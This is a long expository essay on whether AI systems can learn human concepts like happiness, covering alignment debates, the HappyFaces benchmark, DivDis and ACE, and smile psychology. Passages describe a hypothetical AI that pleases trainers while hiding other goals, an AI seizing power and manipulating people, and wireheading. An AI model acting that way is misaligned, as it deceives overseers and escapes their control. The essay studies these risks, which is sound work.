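Many tests of this kind use new photographs that resemble the old ones, as the army's did in the story about tanks, so the objection about distribution shift needs a separate answer. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives one in an essay on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025). He suspects that much of their distrust of machine learning comes down to the complaint that too many functions fit any limited set of data. He thinks this complaint is too general to account for how often trained systems handle unfamiliar inputs well. He grants that image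 classifiers do not process images quite as people do. Someone can alter a photograph of a cat so that it fools a classifier but not a person. The classifier may still be reliable enough for most of the photographs it is actually given.

### Concepts that the world suggests

The natural abstraction hypothesis, proposed by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, may explain why networks might tend to learn human concepts. A balloon contains an enormous number of gas molecules, but nearly everything about them that matters to someone across the room fits into a few numbers, such as temperature and pressure. Wentworth thinks that most of the world is like this. Only a small summary of each thing matters at a distance, and these summaries are roughly the concepts people use. Very different learners should therefore arrive at many of the same concepts, because those concepts are useful to any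 learner.

Pope mentions experiments that fit this idea, in which researchers joined parts of separately trained networks without retraining them, and the combined networks worked. The original networks had apparently come to represent their inputs in similar ways. But they had similar designs and training data, so the experiments do not show that a very different kind of mind would do the same.

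Habryka could accept all this for cars and still deny it for happiness. But Pope pointed out that the most capable models learn mostly from human writing. A model can better predict how a story continues if it represents whether the widow in it is grieving or relieved. Because happiness is very useful for predicting people, a model trained on text can learn the concept even if a mind that studied only stars and rocks might never do so.

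Wentworth applied his hypothesis to human values in *Alignment by Default* (2020). In his scenario, a system first learns to predict a large amount of unlabelled data, and forms a concept of human values along the way. Engineers then use a much smaller set of labelled examples to pick out this concept. The labels can be rough, because they only have to identify something the system has already learned. Wentworth gave this about a 10% chance of producing an aligned AI without any special effort.

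A concept that takes many pages to define from scratch can be picked out with few labels if a network has already learned it from unlabelled data. Suppose the network has learned a million concepts and an engineer wants to pick out one of them. If each label rules out half the remaining candidates, she needs about 20 labels, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. The learner in *Magical Categories*, which had no concepts to start from, needed a label for every possible image.

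The 20 labels must distinguish between the candidates, though. "Happy", "smiling" and "looks happy to a labeller" are all useful for predicting people's behaviour, so all three would probably be among the million candidates. Photographs of laughing friends and weeping mourners fit all three, and another thousand such photographs would not rule any of them out. The hypothesis gives engineers a reason to worry less about bizarre concepts that happen to fit the labels, but much less help in choosing between several sensible ones.

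A more capable learner may even be more likely to learn the wrong concept. Habryka pointed out that a system can reduce its errors by modelling the labellers, including their mistakes. Suppose labellers watch 15 seconds of video and mark an exhausted but polite waiter as happy. A system that has learned "looks happy to a labeller" will match that label, while one that has learned "happy" will not, so training favours the system with the wrong concept. Adding more videos with the same mistake makes the problem worse, and so does improving the system's ability to work out what labellers overlook.

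### Barnett's three tasks

By 2023 people could ask GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, whether a plan was kind or what would make a friend happy, and usually get a sensible answer. Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, argued that this should change some minds at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. He thought critics often unfairly accused MIRI of having expected powerful AI to misunderstand people, and he separated three tasks to avoid making the same accusation.

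| Task | What success would mean for happiness | Barnett's view in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | An AI can predict what makes people happy | MIRI always expected a superintelligence to manage this |
| Ranking outcomes | People can obtain a function that tells them which outcomes are happier | Much easier than MIRI had suggested |
| Caring | An AI acts to bring about the outcomes that rank highly | Still unsolved |

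An AI might know exactly what makes people happy but lie about it or refuse to answer, so its designers couldn't use that knowledge. Barnett wanted a function that people could inspect and use to rank outcomes. Given a description of any outcome, it would return a judgement about as good as an ordinary person's. In principle, people could then connect it to another machine as that machine's goal. He thought GPT-4 was well on the way to providing this, at least for outcomes that people can describe in text, and he expected later models that also handle images to remove most of the remaining errors.

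Barnett collected passages in which MIRI's researchers seemed to treat ranking outcomes as a hard problem in its own right. In one of Yudkowsky's stories, someone wishes for his mother to be further from the centre of a burning building, and the wish comes true in a way that harms her because it left out her health and much else that he cared about. In a 2017 talk, Soares described the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room, and called it a fairly realistic picture of AI. Barnett observed that GPT-4 generally does what people mean when they ask for something, and he did not expect its successors to fail dramatically at tasks like filling a cauldron.

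He also guessed that MIRI had been so pessimistic because its researchers expected machines to master language only just before becoming dangerously capable, which would leave no time to use that mastery for safety. One MIRI researcher conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not foreseen language ability as good as GPT-4's so early. He considered this a reason to revise some of their models of AI, but did not think it made safety much easier.

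MIRI's defenders replied that Barnett had misread the cauldron example. They meant it to show that it is hard to write down even a modest goal in a form that a powerful machine can safely pursue as far as it can, not that a machine would fail to understand the word "fill". A broom whose goal is to be as certain as possible that the cauldron is full will keep adding water, however well it understands English.

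Barnett then accepted a reader's summary of the dispute. MIRI had argued that human values contain so much detail that a machine will not come to care about them by chance. Barnett answered that the detail now fits into a very short instruction, "ask GPT what's good". One sceptic replied that "dial a random phone number and ask" is just as short, and nobody thinks it would make a superintelligence safe. Barnett's supporters found the comparison unfair because a stranger on the phone is slow and knows nothing about the decision, while a language model can be part of the machine that decides and can use everything it has learned.

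The instruction is short, but it helps only if the machine follows it and the answers remain good when the questions are strange. Barnett's evidence concerns familiar questions, so it gives the strongest support to his claim that ordinary human judgement is easier to extract than MIRI had implied.

### Knowing and caring

Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, gave the best-known account of the difference between knowing and caring in *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care* (2013). He was answering people who thought that an AI clever enough to be dangerous would be clever enough to make itself safe. He starts from Yudkowsky's point to Hibbard that an AI judges everything by the goal in its code, even if that goal contains mistakes. The programmers might instruct the AI to replace that goal with a better one once it knows enough about human values, but they would have to express "better" in code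 too, and they do not know how.

Barnett pointed out that Bensinger's genie does care about the goal it received and pursues that goal exactly, against its makers' intentions. Because a mistake in the goal causes the disaster, Barnett thought the old arguments depended on how hard it was to specify goals correctly. If people could now specify them well, Bensinger's example would lose some of its force.

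Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He had always distinguished getting an AI to predict something from getting it to prefer it, and he thought only the second was hard. He compared good predictions to low-friction ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine, which would be useful even though friction in the bearings was never the main obstacle. He also thought a model of how people talk about morality would be a bad thing to put in charge of a superintelligence. He would rather give it unusual aims, such as having little impact on the world, and he thought human writing contained few examples of these. Others disagreed, since people have written about such aims at length.

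Soares warns in the abstract of his paper on value learning that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions would not necessarily act on them, which supports MIRI's account of its own views. But in *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky described the main problem as communication, which supports Davis and Barnett. Yudkowsky seems to have made both arguments, and modern language models are mostly relevant to the one about communication.

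Bensinger later gave a reason why preferences might be harder to train than beliefs. An AI with false beliefs about chemistry will make bad predictions in chemistry, and probably elsewhere, so many kinds of training will push it towards the truth. An AI that does not care about people need not be any worse at chemistry, so the same training need not correct its preferences.

A commenter writing as 1a3orn replied that engineers can design training to penalise whatever they choose. If half of the training examples reward considerate behaviour, an AI that behaves inconsiderately will score badly on that half. Bensinger answered with the example of an AI that wants to calculate digits of pi and has worked out that pleasing its trainers will help it do so. It behaves like an AI that wants what its trainers want, so training has no bad behaviour to penalise. The example shows that an AI can behave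 well during training and still have bad preferences, much as a set of labels can fit several concepts, but it doesn't show that training is likely to produce such an AI.

Another participant asked how anyone could tell whether GPT-4 merely predicts what people want or also prefers it. If behaviour cannot settle the question, anyone who confidently says that it "doesn't really care" needs other evidence. Vojta Kovarik thought that current language models do care about people's preferences, in whatever sense applies to them. He saw the difficulty as getting powerful AIs to care reliably, including when they work on their own for long periods or someone tries to trick them.

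### What people say, and what they would conclude

Part of this disagreement comes from the phrase "human values", which one participant noticed had two meanings. Barnett and most of the commenters used it for the answers people give when asked what they value or what they would do in some situation. MIRI's researchers often used it for what people would conclude after learning much more and thinking for a very long time.

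GPT-4 can give the ordinary answers, but so can a random passer-by. Working out the eventual conclusions might require new moral ideas, which could be as hard to find as scientific discoveries. The same is true of happiness. A model trained on what people say can report that they value friendship and dislike pain, and perhaps that they disagree about the person on a harmless drug high. But its training data doesn't include what they would decide about that person after a century of reflection, because nobody has reflected for that long.

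Soares made a similar point in his reply to Barnett. He was not impressed that a model knows to call an ambulance when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre. He thought the hard part is finding concepts that remain good when a very powerful machine pursues them as far as it can. He doubted that ordinary people could do this directly either, though they might manage it by describing a process, such as careful people thinking the matter through. If that process relied on a language model's picture of those people, however, small errors in the picture could grow into large errors in the result.

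When asked for a prediction, Soares proposed a test in which a model would be trained only on material from before 1990 and then asked what a superintelligent machine should do. He did not expect the next generation of models to come up with the idea of pointing to people's considered judgement, which researchers later came up with. He admitted that the test was only loosely related to the ability he cared about, because having the idea is much easier than carrying it out safely.

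Barnett answered that MIRI's own plans did not always require so much. Yudkowsky had suggested starting with machines that carry out limited tasks. He had argued that describing one task safely might be easier than describing everything people value, though he still expected the work to be extremely hard. Barnett thought that ordinary human judgement is close to what the designers of such a limited machine need, and that GPT-4 was a lot of progress towards it. Hibbard's machine, however, would promote everyone's happiness indefinitely, so it would need something much closer to MIRI's demanding standard.

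### Whether understanding comes in time

Habryka also thought that by the time an AI fully understands what people want, they will probably have lost the ability to change its goals. He expected an AI to work out human morality eventually, perhaps once it had the resources of a whole solar system, but only long after it had taken control. Even a system built only to classify happiness might seize more computing power to reduce its errors before it reached a deep understanding.

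He drew on a comment Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 on *Magical Categories*. An AI with bad goals has good reason to study people, because it needs to predict and manipulate them. It has to work out what can make a particular man believe that a plan is good, but not what he would think if he knew all the facts, because he never will. It could therefore have an excellent model of human behaviour without working out what people would want on reflection.

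This argument fits language models less well. They learned about people by predicting text, long before they could manipulate anyone into handing over power. Habryka acknowledged that they use human concepts for reasons other than deception, and that in 2022 their grasp of complicated concepts had surprised most people, probably including Yudkowsky. He still thought predicting ordinary text gives a model little reason to think carefully about morality.

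GPT-4 gave reasonable answers to ethical questions when, as Pope noted, it still could not reliably count the words in a sentence. Machines thus reached an everyday understanding of human values while people could still retrain them and switch them off. This counts against any forecast that such understanding would arrive only with superintelligence. Habryka's forecast, however, was about a deeper understanding that includes what people would conclude on reflection, which neither GPT-4 nor any person had reached.

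Even if Habryka is right, an everyday understanding of concepts may still be useful. He suggested that an AI might learn what "helpful" or "cautious" means well enough to supervise a slightly more capable AI, which could then help to supervise the next. He thought this looked more promising than it had in 2008. As in Hibbard's plan, weaker machines would help to shape the values of stronger ones, but the concepts they pass on would be more modest than happiness, and people could keep correcting them at each step.

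### Making a concept into a goal

Habryka's remaining claim applies even to a perfectly clear concept. Suppose engineers want an AI to fill the world with diamonds. Everyone agrees what a diamond is, but Habryka said nobody knows how to train a powerful AI to actually pursue diamonds. The same problem would remain for happiness even if engineers had an excellent happiness classifier. He asked Cannell exactly how an engineer should use one to make a separate AI pursue happiness.

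Cannell thought turning a classifier into a goal was fairly straightforward. The kind of goal he had in mind gives each outcome a number, which a classifier can supply by sorting outcomes into k grades of happiness. The number has log₂ k bits of detail, so 1,024 grades give 10 bits. A machine could predict the outcome of each of its plans, describe it in text, and choose the plan with the highest grade. Cannell admitted that the concept would have to hold up over time, but he counted this as part of having a clear concept.

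Developers of language models already do something similar with reward models. Stephen McAleese pointed out in the discussion of Barnett's argument that the reward model in one well-known method starts as a copy of a language model already trained on a large amount of text. It therefore begins with whatever that model has learned about people. This gives engineers a practical way to turn learned concepts into rewards, but the rewards still reflect what people approve of, which may differ from what is good for them.

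Rewards may also not become goals in the way Hibbard's critics assumed. Pope denied that trained systems usually try to maximise their reward. In his view, a reward strengthens whatever thoughts and behaviour came just before it. A companion robot that receives a point for every smile might develop a habit of telling jokes and playing music without forming a plan to manufacture smiles. Its values would depend on which rewards it received and what it was doing when it received them. Pope concluded that the molecular smiley faces follow from Hibbard's design only if one accepts some debatable beliefs about powerful minds, though he still doubted that the design would work.

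But if Pope is right that rewarding a machine for smiles need not make it want smiles, Hibbard also can't assume that rewarding it for real happiness would make it want people to be happy. Even a perfect recogniser of happiness would only partly determine what the machine came to value.

Carlsmith gives a reason to think learned concepts might shape goals anyway. Evolution could not make our ancestors want to spread their genes as such, because they had no concept of genes. Language models learn what "honest" and "helpful" mean before developers train them to behave that way, so the training can build on concepts the models already have. He doesn't think this guarantees good motives, and he finds it plausible that the motives of current systems are rather alien. But he thinks critics who count each case of bad behaviour as evidence should also count the many cases in which models behave well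 in new situations.

He also thinks an imperfect concept may be good enough for some purposes. He imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs in some unusual cases. This AI might still refuse to lie in every dangerous situation it meets, just as two honest people can disagree about odd hypothetical cases and both be trustworthy. Using the concept to rule out bad actions is like recognising cats in unfamiliar photographs. Making the most cat-like image possible is a harder test, because it involves searching for cases where the learned concept and the human one may differ.

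For this reason Carlsmith wants AIs that follow instructions and refuse to seize power, rather than AIs that pursue an ideal future on their own. He accepts that if a powerful enough machine pursued an even slightly wrong long-term goal as hard as it could, the result could be a nearly worthless world. Hibbard's machine had a long-term goal, to make people as happy as possible, so Carlsmith's defence of imperfect concepts does not extend to it.

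## The case for keeping several readings of the examples and asking which was meant

Habryka and Cannell argued about which concept a machine would learn from examples of happy people. Stuart Armstrong, formerly a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and later at the company Aligned AI, thinks the machine should learn several. He accepts that the examples are ambiguous, and wants the system to build the main concepts that fit them and notice when a new case fits some of those concepts but not others. It can then find out which concept its designers meant, for today's systems usually by asking a person.

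In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Armstrong discussed with Daniel Filan an AI that learns its goal from videos of happy people. The usual fear is that it will fill the universe with such videos, and Armstrong agreed that "make videos of happy people" fits the training data perfectly. But an AI with a good model of the world would also know that the videos show real people who are sometimes happy and sometimes sad. He thinks this makes "make people happy" a fairly obvious second candidate goal, far ahead of anything about stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. If so, engineers would need the system to come up with real happiness as a candidate, and then to rule out the videos, but they would not need to define happiness. Armstrong said he believed this strongly but had not proved it.

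### When features come apart

Armstrong uses the term "model splintering" for cases where the features behind a concept or goal stop occurring together. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer Armstrong co-wrote, gives the example of death. People once defined death as the heart stopping, which was easy to observe and occurred together with the other features that mattered, such as never waking up and the brain decaying. Then medicine advanced, and someone whose heart had stopped could be walking the next day. A police AI with the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons for causing multiple deaths. People now generally define death by the brain instead, and would have to revise the definition again if doctors learned to rebuild brains.

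The remedy is concept extrapolation, which means extending a concept to new circumstances while preserving as much of its meaning as possible. Franklin and colleagues think that every concept outside mathematics is a bundle of correlated features, so any of them could splinter, meaning that its features stop occurring together. At a party, smiling, feeling cheerful and telling a friend that one is having a good time usually go together, and a labeller can treat each as a sign of the others. If a machine could fix people's faces in a smile, they could be smiling without feeling cheerful or saying that they were having a good time.

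Some concepts are easy to extend to new cases. A car is still a car after someone paints it a new colour, and physicists kept a recognisable concept of energy when they adopted relativity. Other concepts can reasonably be extended in more than one way. Armstrong points out that the old idea of temperature split into the quantity that physicists measure and the feeling of a hot day. He also says that the statement "all men are created equal" led over time to votes for women, which its writers had not intended. He concludes that people can extend concepts well but sometimes fail to, and that only experiments will show how well machines can do it. Happiness looks like temperature in this respect, because pleasure and satisfaction with one's life could both reasonably be called happiness.

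### The HappyFaces test

Aligned AI introduced a public test of a small part of this problem in *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*. Every image in the HappyFaces collection shows a face with a word written across it. In the labelled images, smiling faces always have the word HAPPY and unsmiling faces always have SAD. An ordinary classifier would probably learn to read the word, because the word stands out more than the expression. That would be a bad mistake if its designers wanted to recognise emotions but correct if they wanted to extract text, and the labelled images don't indicate which they wanted.

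The system also receives unlabelled images, some of which combine a smiling face with the word SAD or an unsmiling face with the word HAPPY. It has to produce two classifiers, one for expressions and one for words, without anyone telling it what the two features are.

| Image | Correct answer by expression | Correct answer by word |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling, HAPPY | happy | happy |
| Not smiling, SAD | not happy | not happy |
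| Smiling, SAD | happy | not happy |
| Not smiling, HAPPY | not happy | happy |

Once the system has both classifiers, it can show someone a smiling face marked SAD and ask for the right label. From the answer, the system learns both how to label that image and which classifier the designers wanted.

The mix rate is the proportion of unlabelled images in which the face and the word conflict. A low mix rate makes the task harder because the system sees few images that separate the two features. Aligned AI set two targets: the lowest mix rate at which both classifiers are right more than 90% of the time, and the average score over mix rates from 0% to 30%.

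The final test uses equal numbers of all four kinds of image, so a score of 0.75 is little evidence that a system has separated the word from the expression. If both of its classifiers read the word, the one that should read the word gives all four correct answers in the table and the one that should read the expression gives two, for a score of six out of eight, or 0.75. A classifier that always reads the word correctly, paired with a coin toss for the expression, would also average 0.75.

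Aligned AI reported that its method scored 0.925 at a mix rate of 10% and averaged 0.903 over the range from 0% to 30%. These scores are about 70% and 61% of the way from 0.75 to a perfect score of 1. The company used a graph to compare its method with DivDis, an earlier method from Stanford University, but didn't print DivDis's scores. It noted that DivDis works best at a mix rate of about 50%, which is outside the range it averaged. Concentrating on low mix rates is reasonable because surprising cases are usually rare. But the company designed the test, chose the targets and held the record, so the comparison is weak evidence that its method was better in general.

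### How DivDis builds a second classifier

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) explains its method, DivDis, with pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand. A classifier could get every training picture right using either the animal or the background. DivDis tries to build one classifier of each kind and then choose between them.

It trains one neural network with several outputs, each acting as a separate classifier, and all of them must match the labels on the training pictures. On a separate set of unlabelled pictures, which includes some cows on sand, training pushes their answers to be statistically independent, so that one classifier's answer doesn't help predict another's. Rewarding disagreement would not be enough, because a classifier could always give the opposite answer to its partner on the new pictures while using the same feature.

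DivDis measures dependence by mutual information:

I = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

Here p(a, b) is the proportion of unlabelled images that the first classifier labels a and the second labels b, and the sum covers every combination of labels. Suppose each classifier calls half of the HappyFaces images happy. If the two always agree, I is 1 bit. If they agree on half of the images, I is 0.

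This explains why DivDis does best at a mix rate of 50%. At 10%, a perfect expression classifier and a perfect word classifier agree on 90% of the images, so their mutual information I is about 0.53 bits. Training penalises this correct pair and may push the two classifiers to disagree about images in which the face and the word match.

DivDis finds the unlabelled pictures its classifiers disagree on most, asks for the correct labels, and keeps the classifier that gets the most right. Lee and colleagues normally used 16 labels, although one was enough on a simple dataset. They also tested DivDis on photographs of birds in which every training picture showed a land bird on land or a water bird on water. On the worst-performing combination of bird and background, DivDis was right 82.4% of the time, while two classifiers trained separately in the ordinary way were right 34.8% of the time. Ordinary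 training led both to rely on the same easy feature, so having two classifiers did not help unless something made them differ.

### Later results

*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) describes Aligned AI's method, ACE. The engineer sets a minimum for how often the classifiers should disagree. If she chooses 10% for 1,000 unlabelled images, ACE picks the 100 on which the classifiers already seem most likely to disagree and trains them to disagree more confidently there. It does not train them to disagree on the other 900. ACE therefore does not penalise the correct pair of classifiers, as long as real conflicts are at least as common as the engineer assumed.

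The researchers tested mix rates from 10% to 100% on six datasets, which did not include HappyFaces. With its minimum set at 10%, ACE beat the other methods when the true mix rate was 10% but did worse as conflicts became more common. With the minimum at 50%, it beat them at mix rates of 50% and above but performed poorly below that. An engineer therefore still needs some idea of how many conflicts to expect. Daniels and colleagues found that the engineer can estimate this from the training results, but they called their rule for this somewhat ad hoc.

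They also tested the bird photographs with a few conflicts left in the labelled set. ACE identified the bird correctly 92.8% of the time, slightly more often than DivDis at 91.0%. ACE was much better at identifying the background, which the labels had not been about. It was right 90.7% of the time, against 72.9% for DivDis. This matters to Armstrong because nobody knows beforehand which concept the designers will want.

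In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023), Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, who work outside the company, report serious weaknesses in DivDis and a similar method called D-BAT. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points when the unlabelled data moved away from the mix that suited each method best. It also fell by up to 20 points with the second-best choice of network and earlier training. By changing the unlabelled data, the researchers could make one kind of network succeed and another do no better than guessing, or the reverse. Inductive bias therefore still affects which concepts the system finds, even when the engineer asks for several.

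### Finding concepts that nobody planted

The HappyFaces image set was designed to contain two features, and the task is to learn two classifiers. Nobody has listed the relevant features for happiness in this way, and an enormous number of concepts fit any ordinary set of labels.

Armstrong answered this with an even simpler example, images of one handwritten digit above another. The training images show two zeros or two ones. People see two features, the upper digit and the lower digit, but every curve of a zero would also sort the training images correctly. The useful division is between top and bottom if the new images show a zero above a one, and between left and right if they show digits whose left and right halves do not match. The system can therefore use the unlabelled images to identify which features no longer occur together, and ignore differences that never matter. He told AXRP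 that the number of possible extrapolations is always huge and growing, but the number of useful and acceptable ones is not.

This is a good answer to the claim that the system would have to consider every possible concept, but present methods may not be able to handle even a moderate number. On a simple problem with points on a plane, Lee and colleagues trained 20 classifiers that together covered the range of straight-line rules fitting the data. But on image datasets, Benoit and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from using more than two classifiers. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that classifiers may also learn to disagree about something irrelevant while still matching the training labels.

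Real correlations can also be harder to spot than a word in capital letters. Lee and colleagues mention chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung, many of which show the thin drain that doctors use to treat it. A classifier can learn to detect the drain and then fail on patients who haven't been treated yet. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a smile dataset with a subtler planted clue. The dataset adds a watermark to the corner of 202,599 celebrity photographs and links the watermark's continuously varying opacity to whether the person is smiling.

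HappyFaces also leaves out the most important difficulty for Hibbard's plan, which is that the feeling behind a smile isn't visible. A system can find images in which the expression and the words conflict because the picture shows both. It can't check an expression against a feeling in the same way, so even a system with a perfect score would only detect smiles.

### Getting the conflicting cases in time

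DivDis and ACE need unlabelled examples in which the concepts disagree. At a mix rate of 0% there are none, and Benoit and colleagues point out that no amount of pressure to disagree can then separate the right concept from the wrong one. An engineer can photograph cows on beaches, but she has no photographs of the cases Yudkowsky's objection was about, the strange things that a much more powerful machine might create.

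Aligned AI said that it ultimately wanted a method that could detect the conflict from a single image, or even from one the system has predicted but not yet seen. A machine considering a plan to manufacture tiny smiley faces could then apply its competing concepts to the predicted result and ask before acting if they disagreed. But it would need to have formed the right concepts already, and to predict the result in enough detail for those concepts to give different answers. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) proposes a way to train disagreeing classifiers without a separate set of unlabelled images. That removes a practical obstacle, but it does not ensure that the classifiers will disagree about the cases people care about.

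### Clustering under another name

One commenter on the HappyFaces announcement thought the task was clustering, or sorting unlabelled data into groups of similar items. A program could sort the images into four groups, then use the labelled images to find which groups were "smiling, HAPPY" and "not smiling, SAD". The other two groups would contain the conflicts. The program could then build two classifiers, each counting a different one of these two groups as happy. The commenter did not expect this crude version to win, because it ignores some of the information in the labels, but thought a specialised clustering program could do better.

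Aligned AI replied that it had meant the images as a toy model of a monitoring tool. Engineers who know their subject would build and supervise the main system, and the tool would alert them when features that used to occur together stopped doing so. The commenter accepted this as a good way to describe the work.

The reply explains what the method is for, but does not show that it differs from clustering. ACE relies on a similar assumption. It is designed to place the boundaries between categories where there are few examples, and Daniels and colleagues cite Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis as a reason to expect human concepts to have boundaries in such gaps. There is a clear gap between HAPPY and SAD, but there may not be one in happiness itself, since people range from miserable to delighted with every degree in between. Any gaps in the data might not fall where people would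 draw the line.

### When the person asked has no answer

The proposal seems to depend on someone being able to answer the machine's question. The designers know what they wanted for a smiling face marked SAD, but people may have no settled answer for some cases of happiness. One reader of Armstrong's work also raised a problem with how to ask. An image classifier can show someone a picture, but a very advanced AI might discover a conflict between two concepts that no person understands.

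Armstrong said that people often misunderstand this part of his view. He regards asking a human as a "stopgap" for current systems and does not expect it to work for AIs much more intelligent than people. He thinks the harder task is getting the right concept onto the list at all. If an AI is undecided between happy people and videos of happy people, he considers most of the problem solved.

When nobody can choose, he suggests that the machine act conservatively by pursuing a mixture of the candidates. One way is to add their logarithms. Suppose the machine has 100 units of resources, and one unit buys either one happy person or 1,000 videos. If it simply adds the number of happy people to the number of videos, it spends everything on videos. If it adds the logarithms and spends x units on people, it maximises

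log x + log(1,000(100 − x)) = log x + log(100 − x) + log 1,000

The maximum is at x = 50. Reducing the resources needed for each video does not change this, because that amount only affects the constant at the end. Half of the resources go to pointless videos, but the people get the other half.

The result is less attractive when the list is long. If 99 wrong candidates each need separate resources, the same rule gives the right one only 1%. Mixing also works badly when two candidates require opposite actions. One concept of happiness might require telling the deceived wife that her husband has gambled away their savings, and another keeping it from her, but the machine can only do one or the other.

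Filan raised an extreme version of this problem. A man wants a high bank balance, but the evidence so far also fits wanting a high balance until the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record that grows every day, reaches a certain length, and a low one afterwards. Armstrong replied that the machine should ignore sudden reversals that no evidence supports, just as scientists do not expect the laws of nature to reverse tomorrow. It could also consider which preferences people want to have, since hardly anyone would want their values to change because of a blockchain. He admitted to AXRP that conservative mixing was a placeholder and not a complete method.

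Armstrong also hopes to directly remove one kind of bad candidate, wireheading, in which a machine takes control of the measurement that determines its reward. For example, it might produce videos of happy people instead of making people happy. He gave about a 40% chance that a formula could define wireheading well enough for designers to exclude it without first defining human values.

### A plucked chicken

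In 2026 a writer on LessWrong began a series of posts on value generalisation, the ability to extend human values to situations that no human has met. This is similar to Armstrong's concept extrapolation. Like Bensinger, the writer thinks that bad predictions can correct an AI's beliefs but not its values. The writer also says that an AI may drop the concept of "human" when another concept predicts better, but people would not want it to if the concept is part of its goal.

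According to the series, people handle an unfamiliar case by noticing that something does not fit, picking out the features that matter, and then weighing them. The writer thinks language models are good at weighing, but only if the description they receive contains the right features. This is a problem for Barnett's suggestion that people could ask a language model which outcomes are good. If someone described a loving relationship so that it sounded like slavery, the model might judge the description sensibly but get the relationship wrong.

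To illustrate this, the writer adapted the story in which Plato defines man as a featherless biped and Diogenes holds up a plucked chicken. In the new version, a scientist defines humans by their upright stature and lack of natural clothing. A listener grabs "one of his fellows" by the neck and says he is not a real human because he is small, pale and a bit stupid. Another listener objects that the fellow fits the definition and it would be wrong to exclude him. The writer asked Anthropic's language model Claude Fable 5 who was right, and it sided with the objector. It recognised the Diogenes story and recommended using a plucked bird to attack the definition, but it did not consider that the fellow might be one.

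This is one reply from one model to a prompt written to mislead it. The writer admits that "fellow" often means a human, and many people would probably make the same assumption. Another participant added that Diogenes' audience could see the chicken, whereas the model had only a few words. The writer answered that systems that describe scenes for a language model will make mistakes too, and gave self-driving cars as an example of machines that still need human oversight in unfamiliar situations. Showing that language models are worse than people at noticing a misleading description would require giving many such prompts to several models and to human readers, and comparing their answers.

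The writer's research programme does not depend on whether new models learn to handle unfamiliar situations well. If they do, the writer thinks the work becomes more urgent, because an AI's goals should include an explicit method for extending values before the AI becomes powerful. The writer also concedes that the research is risky, because the same method would probably make AIs more capable in general.

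## How much a smile says about happiness

Even a perfect smile detector would help Hibbard's plan only if facial expressions are a good guide to feelings. Psychologists have tested whether they are since the 1970s, often by watching people when they had good reason to be happy.

### Happy people who smile, and smiling people who are happy

The share of happy people who smile can be very different from the share of smiling people who are happy. Hibbard's recogniser has to infer feelings from faces, so its accuracy depends on how often smiling people are happy. Psychologists usually measure how often happy people smile, by showing someone a film clip that should make her happy and recording whether she smiles. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a long review of the evidence, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) call inferring a feeling from a face a reverse inference, and warn that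 a good result in the usual kind of experiment does not justify it.

Bayes' rule connects the two quantities:

P(happy | smile) = P(smile | happy) × P(happy) / P(smile)

The vertical bar means "given", so the left-hand side is the probability that someone is happy given that she is smiling. In an invented example, hotel receptionists are happy in 200 of every 1,000 moments at the desk. They smile in 80% of those moments and, because their job requires it, in 40% of the other 800. This gives 160 happy smiles and 320 polite ones. The probability that a smiling receptionist is happy is therefore 160 out of 480, or about 33%, even though happy receptionists smile 80% of the time.

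Now suppose the same people are at home reading, again with invented numbers. They are happy in 600 of every 1,000 moments, but people reading alone seldom smile, so they smile in only 5% of the happy moments and 0.5% of the others. That gives 30 smiles in happy moments and 2 in the others. A smile is excellent evidence of happiness here, since 94% of smiles occur in happy moments. But a machine that relied on smiles to detect happiness would miss 570 of the 600 happy moments.

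Smiles in people's homes and at a hotel could look identical. How strongly a smile indicates happiness depends on how often people in that place are happy and what else makes them smile, and a close-up of a face shows neither. A recogniser trained in people's homes would therefore greatly overestimate the chance that a smiling person at the hotel is happy, even if it never mistook a grimace for a smile.

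### Smiling in company

Bowlers see the result of a throw while facing the pins, then turn round to face their friends. Kraut and Johnston (1979), in *Social and emotional messages of smiling*, used this to separate pleasure at a good throw from the presence of company. Over 1,793 balls, players often smiled while looking at or talking to other people, but not necessarily after a strike or a spare. Over another 166 balls, they rarely smiled while facing the pins and often smiled while facing their friends. Kraut and Johnston also observed 663 pedestrians, who smiled much more when they were talking but only slightly more in good weather than in bad. In 3,726 observations of faces at an ice hockey game, fans smiled when they were socially involved, but also when things went well for their team.

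Kraut and Johnston judged from events, such as a strike or a sunny day, whether people had reason to be happy. Fernández-Dols and Ruiz-Belda (1995) went further by asking. They studied Olympic gold medallists during the award ceremony, and some of the athletes later reported how they had felt at each stage. The medallists smiled for up to 76% of the time while they received their medals and greeted the crowd, but for only 10% of the time while they waited behind the podium and 3% during the national anthem. They reported similar happiness throughout. In 2003 the same two psychologists and their colleagues recorded bowlers after strikes and football fans after goals, with much the same result. Crivelli, Carrera and Fernández-Dols (2014), in *Are smiles a sign of happiness?*, bring these figures together:

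| People observed | Smiling while interacting | Smiling while not interacting |
|---|---|---|
| Bowlers, 1979 | 42% | 4% |
| Hockey fans, 1979 | 27% | 12% |
| Pedestrians, 1979 | 62% | 12% |
| Olympic gold medallists, 1995 | up to 76% of the time | 10% and 3% of the time |
| Bowlers after a strike, 2003 | 78% | 9% |
| Football fans after a goal, 2003 | 70% | 7% |

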